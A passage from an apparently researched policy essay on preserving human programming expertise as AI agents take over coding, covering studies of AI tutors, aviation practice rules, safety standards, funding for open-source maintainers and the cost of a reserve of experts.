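| Chatbot as teacher | 37 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 18 | 49.8 |
| AI Cosmos | 37 | 22.8 | 18.9 | 19 | 68.0 |

In the law trial, AI Cosmos's immediate lead over the ordinary chatbot is unlikely to be due to chance. Only 18 students per group took the retest four weeks later, and chance could explain the remaining differences.

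The differences in programming scores are also too small to be conclusive with groups of this size. Two experts graded the code without knowing which system each student had used. On average, AI Cosmos users properly solved 1.11 of two new problems, ordinary chatbot users 0.76 and teacher chatbot users 0.50. Neither AI Cosmos nor the teacher chatbot would give complete solutions, so any advantage of AI Cosmos probably came from the practice in its workspace. Only 54 of the 100 students who took the opening test finished the study, partly because the researchers excluded those who already knew the material.

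An unrestricted chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, but students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain this. Learning facts about gene editing also differs from learning a skill like debugging. The fixed time limit may have helped too, because nobody could gain by finishing early.

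The evidence for other programming tutors is thin. Teachers interviewed for *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) all preferred indirect hints to runnable code. But *EduGuard* (2026) tested its hint-giving tutor on only ten students, and *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) relied mainly on students' opinions. Even a tutor designed to guide students gave away the solution in 14.5% of the conversations sampled in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026). In *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026), step-by-step records of a running program helped beginners at Delft but had no overall effect at Toronto. Claude Code and ChatGPT now have learning modes, but Michels and colleagues report no evaluation of either.

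Working programmers are unlikely to accept a tool that stops them at every change. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) propose lessons that wait until the programmer has time. Their prototype, SHIELD, reads the reasons a coding agent records for each change. In their example, a programmer asks an agent to fix a payment system that keeps resending failed messages at fixed intervals. The agent makes the program wait longer after each failure and varies the delays at random, so that thousands of senders do not all try again at once. SHIELD flags this as a technique the programmer may not know and adds a question about it to a queue. If the answer reveals a gap, SHIELD offers a short lesson and later checks whether it worked.

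Mehra and colleagues want such teaching to be relevant to the context, based on the agent's reasoning, unobtrusive, selective, adapted to the person and followed by a check. When they published SHIELD in July 2026, they had not yet tested its effect on learning. A busy programmer can ignore the queue of lessons, and short lessons about an agent's choices would give little practice in tracing faults.

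### What schools and employers can require

Schools can teach students how to ask AI for help without asking for the answer. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, compared four such lessons in a first-year programming course, ranging from a two-sentence reminder to step-by-step practice in writing requests with automatic feedback. Among the 431 students who completed the study, requests improved by 8 to 51 percentage points, depending on the lesson, and were still better six weeks later. Final exam results did not differ between lessons. Every group had a lesson, so the study cannot show whether the lessons improved exam results compared with no lesson.

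Beginners could also learn to program without AI before they start using it. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Bergh and Vassar found that students remembered more after working without ChatGPT, and in Sankaranarayanan's study, the novices who had built their pages by hand were the most likely to repair the fault. Both studies compared people with and without AI, but neither tested whether avoiding it for the first year of a degree makes students better programmers by the end.

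Exams and job assessments could test understanding separately from finished work. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied ten experienced developers using an AI assistant. One produced code that passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain it, while another explained the solution well although the code passed only 31 tests. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) proposes that tools should show reviewers where a change departs from a project's conventions, because familiar patterns are easier to understand. It also recommends training in checking AI's work, since skill with AI did not reliably increase with seniority.

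STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted to its 2027 edition to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee introduced the rule because, as it wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author could still read out a script written by AI, so live questions would be a stronger test, but they would take far more of the reviewers' time.

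Employers could reserve posts for juniors even when an agent would be cheaper. Nobody has measured what this does for programming skill, but Britain has tried to make employers pay for training in general. Since 2017, large employers have paid a levy of 0.5% of payroll, which they can spend on training apprentices in England. New apprenticeships in England still fell by about a third between 2015–16 and 2022–23, partly because the rules for apprenticeships changed. Employers also spent much of the money on older workers and existing staff. A scheme for junior programmers would have to specify who the money is for and what they must learn.

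Another proposal is for experienced programmers to do some work by hand. In *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed*, Kam, Miller and colleagues (2025) drew on 21 developers who were expert users of AI and found that they still needed core software engineering skills. They called for training that guards against deskilling, but did not test any such training. A programmer who works without AI for one day a month spends about 5% of their working time that way. For a bank with 1,000 programmers who each cost €150,000 a year, that time costs €7.5 million a year, minus the value of whatever they produce by hand. Many programmers would probably resist, since METR's participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

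Some organisations instead control what AI code they accept. Michels and colleagues describe two-person review at Amazon and a ban on "vibecoded" contributions to the Rust programming language project. These rules may catch mistakes, but reviewing code doesn't give programmers the same practice as writing and debugging it.

### Aviation's practice rules

Aviation has had legal practice requirements for decades. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires US airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. Pilots who fall short must make three more takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest height the airline allows. International relief pilots routinely requalify in simulators, and many domestic pilots did so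 during the pandemic, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* The more general US rule, described in NBAA's *Recent flight experience*, also requires the pilot to have handled the controls alone.

The 90-day rule for airline pilots dates from the 1970s, before most research on automated cockpits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later paid for a study of how pilots' thinking skills fade, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024). It compared eight pilots who met the rule, eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier, each in seven simulated scenarios. Pilots seemed most likely to forget how the navigation computer and automatic flight systems work together. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates also seemed to fade more than planning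 and communication.

Lubold and colleagues did not test pilots who had just passed the 90-day limit, so their study cannot show whether that limit is right. They also found that time away did not explain all the decline. The working 747 pilots Casner studied would have needed recent takeoffs and landings to keep flying for their airlines, yet many lost track of their position without the navigation computer. The rule makes pilots practise manual flying, which the older research found lasts fairly well, but it does not make them practise much of the thinking.

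The FAA's non-binding *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable times for hand-flying on normal flights. *Flying the Needles* suggests moving long-haul pilots to short-haul flights more often. A practice rule for programmers that counted lines written by hand could likewise exercise the wrong skill. Finding a planted fault in an unfamiliar program every few months would exercise something closer to the skill that pilots lost, but researchers have not tested whether this keeps programmers able to handle real failures.

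### What safety standards ask of people and of AI

Existing safety standards regulate software more closely than programmers' practice. Aircraft makers generally follow DO-178C, a guideline that American and European regulators accept. It requires them to trace code to written requirements, test it thoroughly and, for the most critical software, have checks done independently of the author. It does not require programmers to be licensed or to practise a minimum amount. AI-written code has to pass the same checks as any other code. A company that wants to skip a check because it trusts a tool's output must first qualify the tool, which would be very hard for a language model. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, outlined its proposed rules on AI trustworthiness at a September 2026 conference, but these concern AI in aviation generally.

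Rail standards come closest to requiring named, competent people. The European standard EN 50128 required suppliers to name the people in each role and keep evidence of their qualifications and experience. Its successor, EN 50716, has sections on the independence of roles and on staff competence, according to the contents list from NEK (2023), Norway's electrical standards body. EN 50716 also has a table of design techniques that covers AI running inside a safety system. *AI in Railway Software*, from the software company Critical Software, describes the table as prohibiting such AI at every safety level, but promotes AI for drafting requirements and assisting reviews.

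The standards bodies have drafted an amendment to clear up confusion about whether the table also covers AI tools that help write code. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) lists the amendment as open for comment, with publication planned for 2027. According to BSI, the British standards body, the table does not strictly apply to such tools. DIN, the German body, describes the amendment on its *Railway Applications* page as guidance that adds no technical requirements.

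US regulations for nuclear plants require training for people whose work affects safety, so that "suitable proficiency is achieved and maintained". They also require someone other than the original designer to check the design. These rules date from 1970 and do not mention AI. Of the three industries' rules, only these explicitly require people to maintain their proficiency, but they do not require people to show it without AI. In all three industries, a company could record ten years of experience for an engineer who spent them directing AI agents.

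### Paying the people who maintain shared software

Governments can also pay maintainers directly. Germany set up its Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, in 2022. The fund invested more than €23 million in about 60 open-source projects in its first two years. It granted €1 million to the GNOME desktop, about €689,000 to the file-sharing software Samba and about €686,000 to the operating system FreeBSD.

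With the agency's money, FreeBSD's developers made it possible for outsiders to rebuild the system from its public source code and get an identical copy, so a hidden addition like the one in XZ's download package would show up as a difference. But most of the agency's contracts pay for specified improvements, so their results show how much the software improved, not how many people learned to maintain it. The agency has since started a fellowship that pays individual maintainers for general upkeep.

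An older example of paying for people is the encryption library OpenSSL. When researchers revealed its Heartbleed flaw in 2014, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies then pledged $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The project recruited more people and released major new versions. Heartbleed had also brought volunteers and publicity, so this progress was not due to the money alone.

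### What a reserve of experts would cost

The cost of keeping experts in practice depends mainly on how many there are and how much practice they need. Suppose governments and companies jointly want ten experts for each of 300 widely used components and old critical systems, or 3,000 people, and each costs €150,000 a year, including salary and overheads. Suppose also that 4% retire each year and training takes eight years, as in the earlier example of a profession with 100 experts.

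| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI | One working day in five for each expert | €90 million |
| Instructors and test systems | €10,000 per expert | €30 million |
| Successors | 960 trainees at €75,000 each, after subtracting the value of their work | €72 million |
| Total | | €192 million |

These are assumptions, since nobody has counted how many experts are needed or measured how much practice they need to stay competent. If one day a month were enough, the total would fall to about €125 million. If half the trainees dropped out, it could rise to about €264 million. Ten people per component may be too many for a small library and too few for a bank's mainframe.

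The total is roughly 17 times what the German agency spent per year in its first two years, and a small fraction of what the United States spends each year on Stockpile Stewardship, its nuclear weapons programme. Money alone would not guarantee successors, because experienced people would have to spend time teaching them, and many maintainers are already overworked.

### Whether the skill is worth paying for

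These measures could preserve a skill nobody needs. Agents already find faults that experts missed for decades, and the length of task they can handle is growing quickly. Someone who starts eight years of training in 2026 might qualify for work that agents do better by then. The €192 million could instead pay for test copies of old systems, formal specifications or local AI models, which might make critical software safer sooner.

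The objection is strongest against broad measures, such as making every programmer work by hand or capping the accuracy of AI, an idea drawn from the model of knowledge collapse, because they would burden people who may never touch a critical system. A small reserve is easier to justify as insurance. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and, by one estimate, cost large American companies $5.4 billion. A shortage of experts did not cause that outage, but it indicates how much a widespread failure can cost. The reserve would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of that size about every 25 years.

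Keeping some experts is also easier to reverse than losing them. A government can stop paying for a reserve in any year, but if it lets the skill lapse, it may need a decade to train people again. This argument would justify keeping almost any dying skill, so it needs a limit. Each year, the organisers could plant faults in copies of real systems and compare how agents perform with and without the experts. If the experts no longer improved the results, even when the agents were wrong or unavailable, the money would be better spent elsewhere.
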